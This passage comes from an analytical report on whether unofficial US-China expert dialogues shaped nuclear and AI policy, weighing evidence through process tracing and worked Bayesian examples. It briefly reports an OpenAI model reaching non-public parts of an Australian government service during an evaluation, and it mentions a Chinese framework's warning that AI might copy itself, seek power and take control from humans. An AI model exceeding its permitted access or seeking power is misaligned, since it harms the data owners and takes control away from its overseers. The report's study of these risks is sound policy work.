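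Sceptics can object that the signatories selected themselves, since people who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risks from AI are likely to believe in them already. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed the Beijing statement, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" at the meeting, but this self-selection makes the agreement less surprising. Six people signed all of the first four statements, and two of them, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave, run organisations that have convened the series. Four Safe AI Forum staff members signed the Venice statement. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of these four statements.

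Defenders can reply that a statement's value depends on who signed it and what they risked by signing, not on how well it represents scientific opinion. The head of Zhipu, for example, had more to lose than a philosopher because he was endorsing limits on his own products. Participants in the larger Singapore meetings also agreed that loss of control deserved serious research, which suggests that the concern extends beyond the IDAIS circle. But this support is only partly independent, because eight of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement. The organisers could answer the criticism better by inviting a few well-known doubters and publishing their reasons for not signing.

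Another objection is that extreme risks are the wrong priority. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal, lists mass unemployment and human rights violations alongside engineered pandemics. A March 2026 declaration by The Elders, a group of former leaders, calls for a broader idea of AI safety that covers social, political and economic effects, and criticises armies for putting commercial AI into weapons too early. Brookings reports that when the UN held consultations before its 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford publication, thought it unclear whether China's leaders worried about alignment in the way safety researchers do.

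The signatories have a fair answer to part of this criticism. In March 2024, an AI system that could carry out serious cyberattacks by itself seemed a distant danger to many people, but two years later a developer was restricting a model for fear of something close to it. Rivals can also sign a short list more easily than one that includes surveillance or labour rights. But Chinese and American scientists cannot decide for everyone else which risks come first. A minister in a poor country may reasonably see little in the statements for that country's citizens, and the statements offer no help to someone who has already lost a job or been harmed by a biased system.

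The statements' most obvious weakness is that they are not binding. The first two asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that investment in AI capabilities was still growing faster than safety work. The statements also set no penalty if a signatory's company crosses a red line.

Scientists cannot impose duties on governments, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to. They can supply ideas that help officials negotiate, as the Pugwash scientists did. But some signatories run companies and laboratories and could apply the standards there without waiting for a law. Zhipu's chief executive could publish how each new model performs against the five Beijing red lines, and Anthropic's staff could press their company to do the same. The results would be imperfect, but they would show whether the signatories considered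 themselves bound by the red lines.

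## Judging whether a dialogue changed policy

When a government rule resembles something that experts proposed in an unofficial dialogue, the officials may have taken the idea from the dialogue. Or they may have read the same research as the experts, copied another country or thought of it themselves. Published texts alone seldom show which of these happened.

An evaluator has to distinguish between outputs, intermediate effects and outcomes. Outputs are what a dialogue produces directly, such as meetings, reports and joint statements. Intermediate effects are changes in people's beliefs and contacts, such as when a participant gives up a mistaken belief or an official gets to know someone in Beijing they can call. Outcomes are changes in what governments or companies do.

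The glossaries from the Brookings and Tsinghua teams are outputs. If an American officer now understands what a Chinese colleague means by "autonomous weapon", that is an intermediate effect. An outcome requires a further change, such as negotiators defining the term differently because of what the officer told them.

### Five steps

If the American and Chinese militaries agreed to warn each other before exercises with drone swarms, members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue would probably claim some credit, because one of them, Colin Kahl, has already proposed this.

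An evaluator first states the claimed outcome precisely, including who changed what and when. "Better military relations" is too vague, but anyone can check whether two defence ministries agreed in writing to give 48 hours' notice. IDA, an American defence research institute, chose a suitably narrow question when it assessed unofficial nuclear talks with China. It asked how much the talks had improved American understanding of China's nuclear forces.

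The next step is to describe what would have happened without the dialogue. The militaries might have agreed anyway, agreed two years later or settled for a weaker rule. Bringing an agreement forward by two years is useful, but a smaller achievement than making it possible.

The evaluator then lists rival explanations, preferably before reading the evidence, because someone looking only for signs of a dialogue's influence can easily find them. Perhaps a near-collision frightened both militaries, or the two presidents wanted something to announce at a summit and their staff picked an easy measure. More than one explanation can be true, since a near-collision could make the generals want a rule and the dialogue could supply the text.

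The next step is to trace how ideas and wording may have passed from the unofficial talks into government. This means finding out who attended the dialogue, whom they briefed, and whether those officials worked on the agreement. It also means finding out when each phrase first appeared in an official draft.

Finally, the evaluator looks for evidence from officials who had no part in the dialogue. The best witness might be a ministry lawyer who drafted the clause and has never met Kahl. The evaluator does better to ask her where the clause came from before mentioning the dialogue, since a polite official will agree that the experts were helpful. She may also have her own reasons to claim the idea, so her drafts are more reliable evidence than her memory.

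### How much a clue proves

Process tracing tests a causal claim by looking for the evidence each step should have left. Its users sort that evidence into four tests, which BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* describes for evaluators.

A straw in the wind makes a claim a little more or less likely. An example would be a meeting between Kahl and defence officials in the year before the agreement. A hoop test is one that a true claim must pass. If the official draft is older than the dialogue's proposal, the draft cannot have come from the proposal, and the claim fails. If the proposal is older, the claim passes, but this proves little because many other proposals are also older than the draft.

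A smoking gun, such as a memo used to send the clause to a negotiator, strongly supports a claim, but failing to find one weakens the claim only slightly. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others, though BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely have evidence this good.

In practice, clues are often weaker than their labels suggest. Mahoney points out that hoop tests and smoking guns become straws in the wind when there is serious doubt about the facts. For example, if nobody knows when officials began drafting, the hoop test on dates can no longer rule anything out.

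### A worked calculation

The four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, according to an article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014). Bayesian logic gives a rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding that evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of finding it if the claim is false. The posterior odds are the odds that the claim is true after considering the evidence.

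In this example with invented numbers, an evaluator first gives a 20 per cent chance to the claim that negotiators got the drone clause from the dialogue. That means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

She finds that the agreement and the dialogue's report both use the phrase "advance notification of major exercises". If the negotiators used the report, she would expect such a match 80 per cent of the time. But diplomats use phrases like this so often that she would expect a match 50 per cent of the time even if the negotiators had never seen the report. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. To convert the odds to a probability, she divides them by the odds plus one, which gives the claim a 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29 per cent, chance of being true.

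Suppose she finds an email in which a negotiator thanks a dialogue member for the clause and asks colleagues to insert it. Such emails are hard to find, so she would have only a 30 per cent chance of finding one if the claim were true, and perhaps a 1 per cent chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 7.5 and the probability to about 88 per cent.

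Each row of the table starts again from 20 per cent.

| Clue | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dialogue's report is older than the official draft | 100% | 70% | 1.4 | 26% |
| Both texts use a common phrase | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
| An email documents the handover | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| A search finds no such email | 70% | 99% | 0.7 | 15% |

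Shared wording can be strong evidence of influence if it is unusual enough. If the dialogue's text and the policy both required notice for exercises with more than 37 drones, a coincidence would be hard to believe. Suppose the chance of such a match were 40 per cent if the dialogue had influenced the policy and 2 per cent if it had not. The likelihood ratio would be 20, and the probability of influence would rise from about 20 to 83 per cent.

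An evaluator can multiply the ratios for several clues only if the clues are independent. Two participants who tell the same story, for example, may have heard it from each other. The email is also not enough to show that the agreement depended on the dialogue, because busy negotiators sometimes copy a text for a rule they would have adopted anyway. The evaluator would need other evidence, such as a record that one military had rejected the idea until its own experts came home and argued for it.

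### Pugwash and missile defence

The best-studied nuclear case is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet systems for shooting down nuclear missiles. Each country could defend two sites, and from 1974 only one. American scientists had two arguments for limiting defences. If one country built a shield, the other could respond most cheaply by building enough missiles to overwhelm it. A shield would also work better against the few missiles left after a surprise attack than against a full arsenal, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to fire first.

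*Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) reports that American scientists proposed a treaty to Soviet colleagues as early as 1964. The question is whether these conversations, at and around the Pugwash Conferences, changed Soviet policy.

In *The Emergence of Cooperation*, Adler (1992) traces how a group of American experts developed a theory of arms control, how the US government based its negotiating position on it, and how the theory spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. This history of ideas in both countries is good evidence that experts mattered, but weaker evidence that dialogue did, because Soviet leaders could have learned the theory from American negotiators.

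Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) looks more closely at the contacts between scientists. He used Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides, and concludes that such outsiders "at times played a crucial role" in Soviet policy. Abrams (2001), in a review also called *Unarmed Forces*, praises him for comparing their influence with other explanations. But the archives were disappointing. Notes of a conversation with him, in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, record that there was "not as much there as one might hope".

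Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* checks each step of Evangelista's argument, mostly by reassessing his evidence rather than adding new evidence. The strongest step is that American scientists changed Soviet scientists' minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the case against missile defence. Later that year he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who had met him before and after credited the change to informal meetings in between.

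Some confirmation comes from the Soviet side. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* recounts that in the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to their American counterparts, recalling that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists that missile defence was futile. The committee was also asking for the Americans' current views on missile defence, so it had a reason to be generous about their past influence.

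The next link, from the scientists to the Soviet leadership, is weaker. The scientists had connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to members of the government's arms control commission. When a scientist and a military official in the Soviet delegation disagreed over missile defence at a 1967 conference, the leadership noticed. But Rani finds very little evidence that scientists appealed to the leaders directly. Soviet officials did use the scientists' arguments in the negotiations, though they may have been adopting the Americans' terms to show that they were willing to negotiate.

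The Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign. Brezhnev wanted an arms control success, and his engineers may have told him that the defences did not work, in which case he was giving up very little. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the engineers were still hopeful, which would make the scientists' warnings crucial. Yet she calls the case a "big win" for track two. A commenter on the study reasonably found these judgements hard to reconcile. An even chance that the warnings were crucial is a reason for a funder to take the case seriously, but it does not show that Pugwash produced the treaty.

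The American government had mixed motives too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, wanted a dozen missile-defence bases because he expected American technology to be better. In August 1969 the Senate funded the first phase only because the vice-president broke a 50-50 tie. Laird then supported a strict treaty because it would limit the Soviet Union to the same small number of sites that Congress would fund for the United States. When Congress seemed likely to fund more, his department demanded four American bases for each Soviet one.

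Laird therefore backed a limit that the scientists wanted without accepting their reasons. Anyone who compared only the treaty with the scientists' papers would have missed this. The State Department and the arms control agency did argue, like the scientists, that missile defences were destabilising, but they needed help from a reluctant Senate.

### The scientists' glossary

American and Chinese scientists have discussed arms control since 1988 through a committee of the US National Academies and a Chinese scientists' group. In 2008 they published a nuclear glossary in English and Chinese. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, explains that experts had paused their debates to work on vocabulary because the debates were pointless without a common language.

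Santoro thinks this work greatly improved the discussions, although the experts still disagreed about some terms. "Strategic stability" was especially difficult because no government, including the American one, had officially defined it. The Americans used it narrowly, to mean preventing nuclear crises and arms races, while the Chinese applied it to almost all of foreign policy.

China later led the work on the five nuclear powers' 2022 glossary. The timing is consistent with the scientists' work having influenced it, but Santoro describes the official glossary only as a similar effort. The governments may have run into the same problem themselves, or wanted to show other countries some progress. An evaluator could compare the entries and find out whether anyone who worked on the 2008 book advised the Chinese foreign ministry. Until somebody does, the official glossary is only weak evidence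 that the scientists' work changed policy.

### Fifteen years of track 1.5 talks

The closest precedent for the AI dialogues is a series of track 1.5 nuclear talks between the United States and China from 2004 to 2019. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. A Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on them, or nearly $230,000 a meeting.

Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, say the Americans wanted to learn about Chinese thinking and prepare the ground for official nuclear talks. They call the result a "mixed success", based on their own experience, private conversations with participants, and meeting reports, several of which Santoro wrote. Santoro helped organise the talks, and the Pentagon agency that sponsored them also sponsored the review. Roberts, who also took part, used project reports and private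 notes, and his volume includes chapters by two Chinese participants.

The talks did fairly well at teaching each side about the other. At first the Chinese participants read out prepared statements, and people took three to five years to speak with much confidence. The word "deterrence" caused trouble because it suggested blackmail to the Chinese participants, who looked alarmed when an American spoke of "strengthening deterrence".

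By the late 2000s Chinese participants were disagreeing with each other in front of the Americans. In 2008 the Americans learned that Beijing was reviewing its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Officers from China's missile force did not attend the early meetings, later sat silently along the wall, and eventually took seats at the table and presented papers.

Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes in Roberts's volume that the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was genuine, though they still doubted that it would survive an extreme crisis. Roberts supports her account in his own chapter, where he concludes that China had designed its forces to fit the policy. This is good evidence of an intermediate effect because it comes from both sides. The knowledge may not have lasted. Chinese experts had explained that their country would improve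 its weapons without greatly increasing their number, but by 2020 Roberts was asking whether the growing arsenal still followed that logic.

The talks won over the Chinese experts but failed to bring about official talks. Presidents Bush and Hu had agreed to an official nuclear dialogue in 2006, but it led to only one meeting of defence experts, in 2008. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants openly favoured official talks. Roberts reports that the Chinese experts, apparently unanimously, advised accepting the American invitation, and that the Communist Party rejected their advice. One of the experts told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

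The unofficial dialogue may even have made official talks less urgent. The Chinese eventually argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well. The Americans repeatedly warned that they might withdraw support for the unofficial talks, and in 2019 they did. China had still not agreed to official talks by late 2020, which suggests that the unofficial channel was not the main obstacle. But this is weak evidence, because relations were deteriorating for many other reasons at the time.

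Roberts calls the dialogue a success that "exceeded expectations", but he admits that it began without clearly defined objectives, which made expectations easier to exceed. He lists informing American policy among its benefits, partly by testing reactions to a few ideas, yet elsewhere he writes that American policy had not adapted to what the meetings revealed. Santoro and Gromoll's finding of failure is more persuasive than the praise, because organisers have little reason to invent a failure.

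### Why the record looks better than it should

Nearly all the evidence on these nuclear talks comes from participants or interviews with them. They know the most, but they have given years to the work and often hope for more funding. NTI (2025), an American non-profit, called its own talks with China on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use "extremely productive". NTI (2026) reported on a further meeting that again recommended more engagement. Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor writing in Roberts's volume, says contacts between experts helped the negotiations on the nuclear test ban and on Iran's nuclear programme, but does not describe a particular idea or conversation. Such claims may be true, but nobody can check them without details.

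People also write mostly about successes. Another commenter on Rani's study, a doctoral student working on arms control, warned that she would learn little about ordinary dialogues by choosing Pugwash because it succeeded. Rani replied that she wanted to know how much good the best dialogues can do, since a few large successes may account for most of the benefit. This is a reasonable aim, but a funder also needs to know how many dialogues achieve nothing. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) reports a more typical result. Participants in US-China nuclear talks hoped that Presidents Trump and Xi would discuss nuclear weapons, but the two men concentrated on economics when they met in October 2025.

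Secrecy makes it harder both to detect real influence and to disprove false claims of it. In the worked example, failing to find an email lowered the probability only from 20 to 15 per cent, because most such emails stay hidden. If the ministry had opened its files, and a real handover had a 90 per cent chance of appearing in them, finding no record of one would have lowered the probability to about 2 per cent. Convenors of secret talks could make later checks easier by giving dated copies of their memos to an archive that will release them after ten or twenty years.

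### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

The US-China nuclear talks are a better guide to AI dialogue than Pugwash, because they involved the same two governments and some of the same people. Yao, for instance, sits on the academic committee of the Tsinghua centre that runs the AI dialogue with Brookings. The Party rejected its nuclear experts' advice, so persuading a well-connected Chinese academic may not change Beijing's policy.

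However, China and the United States are more evenly matched in AI than in nuclear weapons. Santoro and Gromoll think China avoided official nuclear talks because, as the weaker power, it had more to lose from openness. Chinese AI models have come close to the best American ones, and Beijing has agreed to official talks on AI, so refusal to talk is less of an obstacle than it was in the nuclear dialogue.

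AI researchers also have many more ways to learn from each other than Cold War scientists did. When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security, which is one of Rani's main reasons for thinking that Pugwash made a difference. Chinese and American engineers read each other's papers and download each other's models. If a Chinese laboratory adopts an American safety test, it is more likely to have learned of the test from a published paper than from a closed meeting. The claim that a dialogue had influence is more credible for subjects that people do not publish about, such as accidents inside a laboratory or the role of AI in military command.

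The nuclear experts needed four or five years to agree on basic concepts. AI models change within months, so a dialogue at that pace could finish work on a test after it had become useless, though definitions of human control should last longer. Technical exchanges can also end suddenly. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began working together in 1996 and stopped in 1998 amid allegations of Chinese spying. The dispute over distillation could likewise end cooperation between AI laboratories.

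Private companies control their own safety tests, so an evaluator who studies only government policy may miss a dialogue's main effect. But a company may also have changed its tests because of a customer, an insurer, a new law or a competitor. However, many companies publish their safety policies and later revisions, which can date a change more precisely than the Soviet archives could.

Compliance is also harder to check. Even the ABM Treaty needed detailed definitions of permitted radars and tests because research was difficult to monitor, and most AI work is more like that research than a missile base. Two governments might adopt a dialogue's proposal to keep humans in control of a weapon, and one could then quietly change the software. An evaluator could prove that the agreement included the dialogue's proposal and still not know whether either military had changed what it does.

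## Testing the claim that dialogue shaped AI policy

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have made a few agreements on AI, and members of the unofficial dialogues had usually suggested something similar beforehand. China has also written rules and set up a safety association, and its companies have made promises that echo the scientists' statements. For each case, this section calls the claim that dialogue mattered *shown* if officials or documents from outside the dialogue record how the idea reached officials. It calls the claim *plausible* if the dates and contacts fit but other explanations fit too, and *unsupported* if the only evidence is a resemblance.

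### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had not said this together before.

In their 2020 essays, the Brookings and Tsinghua experts asked only for "appropriate human oversight or control" of AI weapons in general. But the points of agreement that Brookings published in April 2024 included a human decision on nuclear use, seven months before the two presidents agreed to the same principle in Lima. An official looking for something both presidents could accept could already have drawn on that example.

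The American government made this commitment even earlier. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. Colin Kahl ran Pentagon policy when the review came out and later led the American side of the Brookings talks, so the dialogue may have taken the principle from the government.

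Washington therefore did not need the dialogue to think of the idea, but the dialogue could still have helped Beijing accept it. CISS, the Tsinghua centre behind the talks, does research for the foreign ministry, and its members could have reported that the Americans wanted a simple promise and not access to China's nuclear forces.

The White House credited official talks. Its summary of the Lima meeting presented the points on AI as building on the governments' own dialogue and on their support for each other's resolutions at the United Nations. Concordia AI similarly wrote in a May 2026 issue of its newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, that the Geneva round of May 2024 "produced" the nuclear agreement. Concordia AI works closely with people in the unofficial dialogues and had no obvious reason to leave them out. But the Geneva round went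 badly, and six months passed between it and Lima, so "produced" may also overstate the role of official talks.

The promise also required little of either government. Neither had announced a plan to let a machine launch its missiles, and both remain free to use AI for early warning, choosing targets or advising the president. Biden had two months left in office and presumably wanted a result from his last meeting with Xi, who could give him one without changing China's forces.

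Chinese experts have since tried to build on the principle. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of CISS proposed extending it "horizontally" to the other nuclear powers and "vertically" through detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks. Britain and France have already made the promise, so extending it horizontally mostly means persuading Russia. Adding detailed rules would be harder, because the two militaries would have to discuss what their systems do in the lead-up to a human decision.

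The leaders may have gone further in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after their meeting in Shenzhen that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, and it sounds like what the experts wrote in 2020. But "involved" is broad enough to include a drone that picks its own targets, as long as a person launched it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions, so it is unclear whether the two sides agreed to the same thing.

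It is plausible that the dialogue made the American principle in the 2024 statement easier for Beijing to accept. A stronger verdict would require a Chinese official's account or an early draft. The larger claim, that the experts supplied the principle, is unsupported.

### Official talks since 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials hold the first talks on AI, in Geneva |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold government talks on AI |
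| 20 September 2026 | Officials discuss AI during trade talks in New York |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Both governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent describes what the Americans expect from both |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

More than two years passed before another round followed Geneva. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they could start within four to eight weeks. They took about 18 weeks to start. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the new channels would deliver.

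The first exchange took place during the eighth round of trade talks, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed it four days later. By "first", the ministry means the first under the trade mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier. The change of setting matters because foreign ministries and technical agencies had staffed the Geneva talks, whereas trade officials were now handling AI alongside tariffs and investment.

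Both governments then announced the dialogue in nearly the same words at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

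*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House maintained the two sides had agreed to use the new name. If so, Beijing ignored the agreement within a day. President Trump prefers the term because he dislikes the word "AI", but many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. By that definition, the American text would cover no existing system, while the Chinese text would cover every chatbot. Diplomats will probably treat the two names as equivalent. But the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had spent years comparing terms to prevent such mismatches, and this one appeared in the title of the first agreement they might have influenced.

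### What the incident channel consists of

Little is publicly known so far about the channel beyond the agreement to have one. Bessent gave the fullest description in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said each side would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command.

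Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, and this was still true two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, and that China's summary did not include the work areas Bessent listed.

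These gaps would matter in practice. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the American government might have considered this a minor fault for the company to handle, while China might have suspected an intrusion by a foreign state. A phone line would have helped only if someone in Washington had known about the fault and thought it worth a call.

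According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, a working channel would require the two sides to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the writer that the governments had left specific questions for November because time had been very short in September.

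One of those questions is who decides that an incident is serious. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary republished on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Wang (2026) identifies this as the main dispute and says Beijing is unwilling to let Washington set the threshold alone. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had similarly warned in May that, although she wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports, China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks defined by the United States.

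It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The governments had still not announced a date on 17 November. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later mentions AI risks but not the dialogue or the channel. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the next exchange as set for November. There appears to have been no public report of a session by early December.

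The officials may have met quietly, since the September exchange also became public only afterwards. Or they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had first met six days earlier. A ministry that was publicising meetings that week would probably have wanted to mention one on AI, so its silence is slight evidence that the exchange was delayed.

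Abiri mainly argues that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments' next discussions to cover what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. This is close to what Bessent said he expected and what the scientists asked for at Venice and London.

### What unofficial talks may have contributed

Members of the dialogues had certainly been raising the subject. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official AI talks to resume, and in February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao Qian of CISS proposed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". Cai's article, published two days later, also called for crisis communication and early warning.

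The May articles came too late to have prompted the summit's agreement to talk, but they came four months before the channel. The idea was older than the articles, since Chinese and European experts had recommended better exchange of information about incidents after their meetings in 2024 and 2025. The proposals therefore preceded the channel, but this is weak evidence that they influenced it, because governments usually think of a hotline when they fear a misunderstanding. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963.

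Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and told its members to expect an exchange on safety testing. A year earlier, delegates to a dialogue run by the committee had recommended official talks on the same subject. This similarity is weak evidence of influence, because American officials often give speeches on China there and pre-release testing was a common proposal by 2026. But the committee clearly has the Treasury's attention, and its people could have briefed Bessent's staff. A record of such a briefing would be much stronger evidence than similar wording.

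The other hint comes from a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, who interviewed core members of the US-China track-two talks, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. Its first suggestion for November was that the two governments agree on how to classify and grade AI risks. A year earlier in Dubai, the Brookings and Tsinghua experts had discussed sorting risks into tiers. The idea seems to have passed from the dialogue to a commentator with official readers, or at least to have had supporters in both places. That is an intermediate effect, and the governments' own announcements don't mention grading risks.

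Experts and officials can also use similar wording because the experts took it from the government. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay that presented AI as an area for "constructive strategic stability". The two presidents later adopted the formula "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The think tank may have given them the phrase, but more probably its writers knew what officials planned to say. In that case, comparing only the dates would wrongly suggest that the phrase came from the experts.

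### Rival explanations

The best alternative explanation for the May talks is that AI models had become more powerful. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and the Chinese think tank's essay cited Mythos as an example of why AI risk had become a global issue. Bessent said the talks aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had run exercises on threats from non-state groups in November 2025, so they were not simply reacting to Mythos. But Bessent, as US treasury secretary, could have learned about an American company's model without help from a think tank.

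The second explanation is a near miss during the war with Iran in the spring of 2026. According to a CNN story that Wang summarises, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

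CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks. Wang concludes from the dates that the ship led to the channel, although he concedes that neither government has connected the two. The sequence is suggestive, but the story appeared too late to explain why the dialogue was planned. The two presidents had agreed in May to talk, and Reuters was reporting plans for the dialogue by 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). The CNN story might still explain why officials gave the channel priority, and if American officials knew about the ship in May, the event could have influenced them long before the public heard of it.

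Chinese and European experts had already discussed a scenario much like this one, which is good evidence that track-two participants can anticipate a problem. It is weaker evidence that they influenced policy, because a government that has just nearly boarded another country's ship for no reason does not need the experts' scenario to see that a phone line would be useful.

Trade bargaining explains much of the agreement's form. Before the summit, eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that economic officials were discussing the AI channel while they prepared the leaders' other business. In the same series of meetings, the two governments extended a trade truce to January 2027 and set up boards for trade and investment. An AI dialogue costs neither side any tariff revenue, so it is convenient to add to such a package. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen,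 thought the two governments might prefer easy subjects that show results, such as farm trade, to contentious ones such as AI. He may be right about AI policy in general, but it is still easy for governments to agree to discuss it.

According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators instead said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference in July. Trump and Xi had agreed to talk two months earlier, so those partnerships cannot have been the original reason.

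Trump and Xi also expected to meet four times in 2026 and needed something to announce each time. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the Washington summit, which makes the AI channel look like one of the summit's more substantial results. Americans in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation, and a dialogue with China let Trump respond without imposing any. He said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

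Xi had other reasons for agreeing to the dialogue. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has often dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who wants AI to develop under human control. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman called the AI dialogue "integral" to the strategic stability formula. Beijing therefore values the dialogue partly as a symbol of a relationship between equals, and would have done so even if no expert had proposed it.

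The leaders' politics is the best of these explanations for the decision to talk. Track-two dialogue continued throughout the gap after Geneva, with Brookings and Tsinghua holding more than one round a year, but it could not restart the official talks. Those restarted when the two presidents wanted a series of successful summits. Stronger models gave officials something to discuss, and the ship may have added some urgency.

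The claim that dialogue shaped the decision to open official talks is therefore *unsupported*, but it is *plausible* that dialogue shaped the agenda, including the idea of an incident channel. The experts had written about incidents, testing and non-state actors before the officials took up those subjects, and some of those experts had access to the officials. A dated memo to either delegation could settle the question, particularly if it contained an unusual detail that later appeared in the channel's rules, but there are currently no public rules to compare it with.

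### Chinese rules on loss of control

In September 2024 China's technical committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It includes a warning that future AI systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. Six months earlier, the scientists at the Beijing IDAIS meeting had included self-replication and power seeking in their red lines and met senior Chinese officials.

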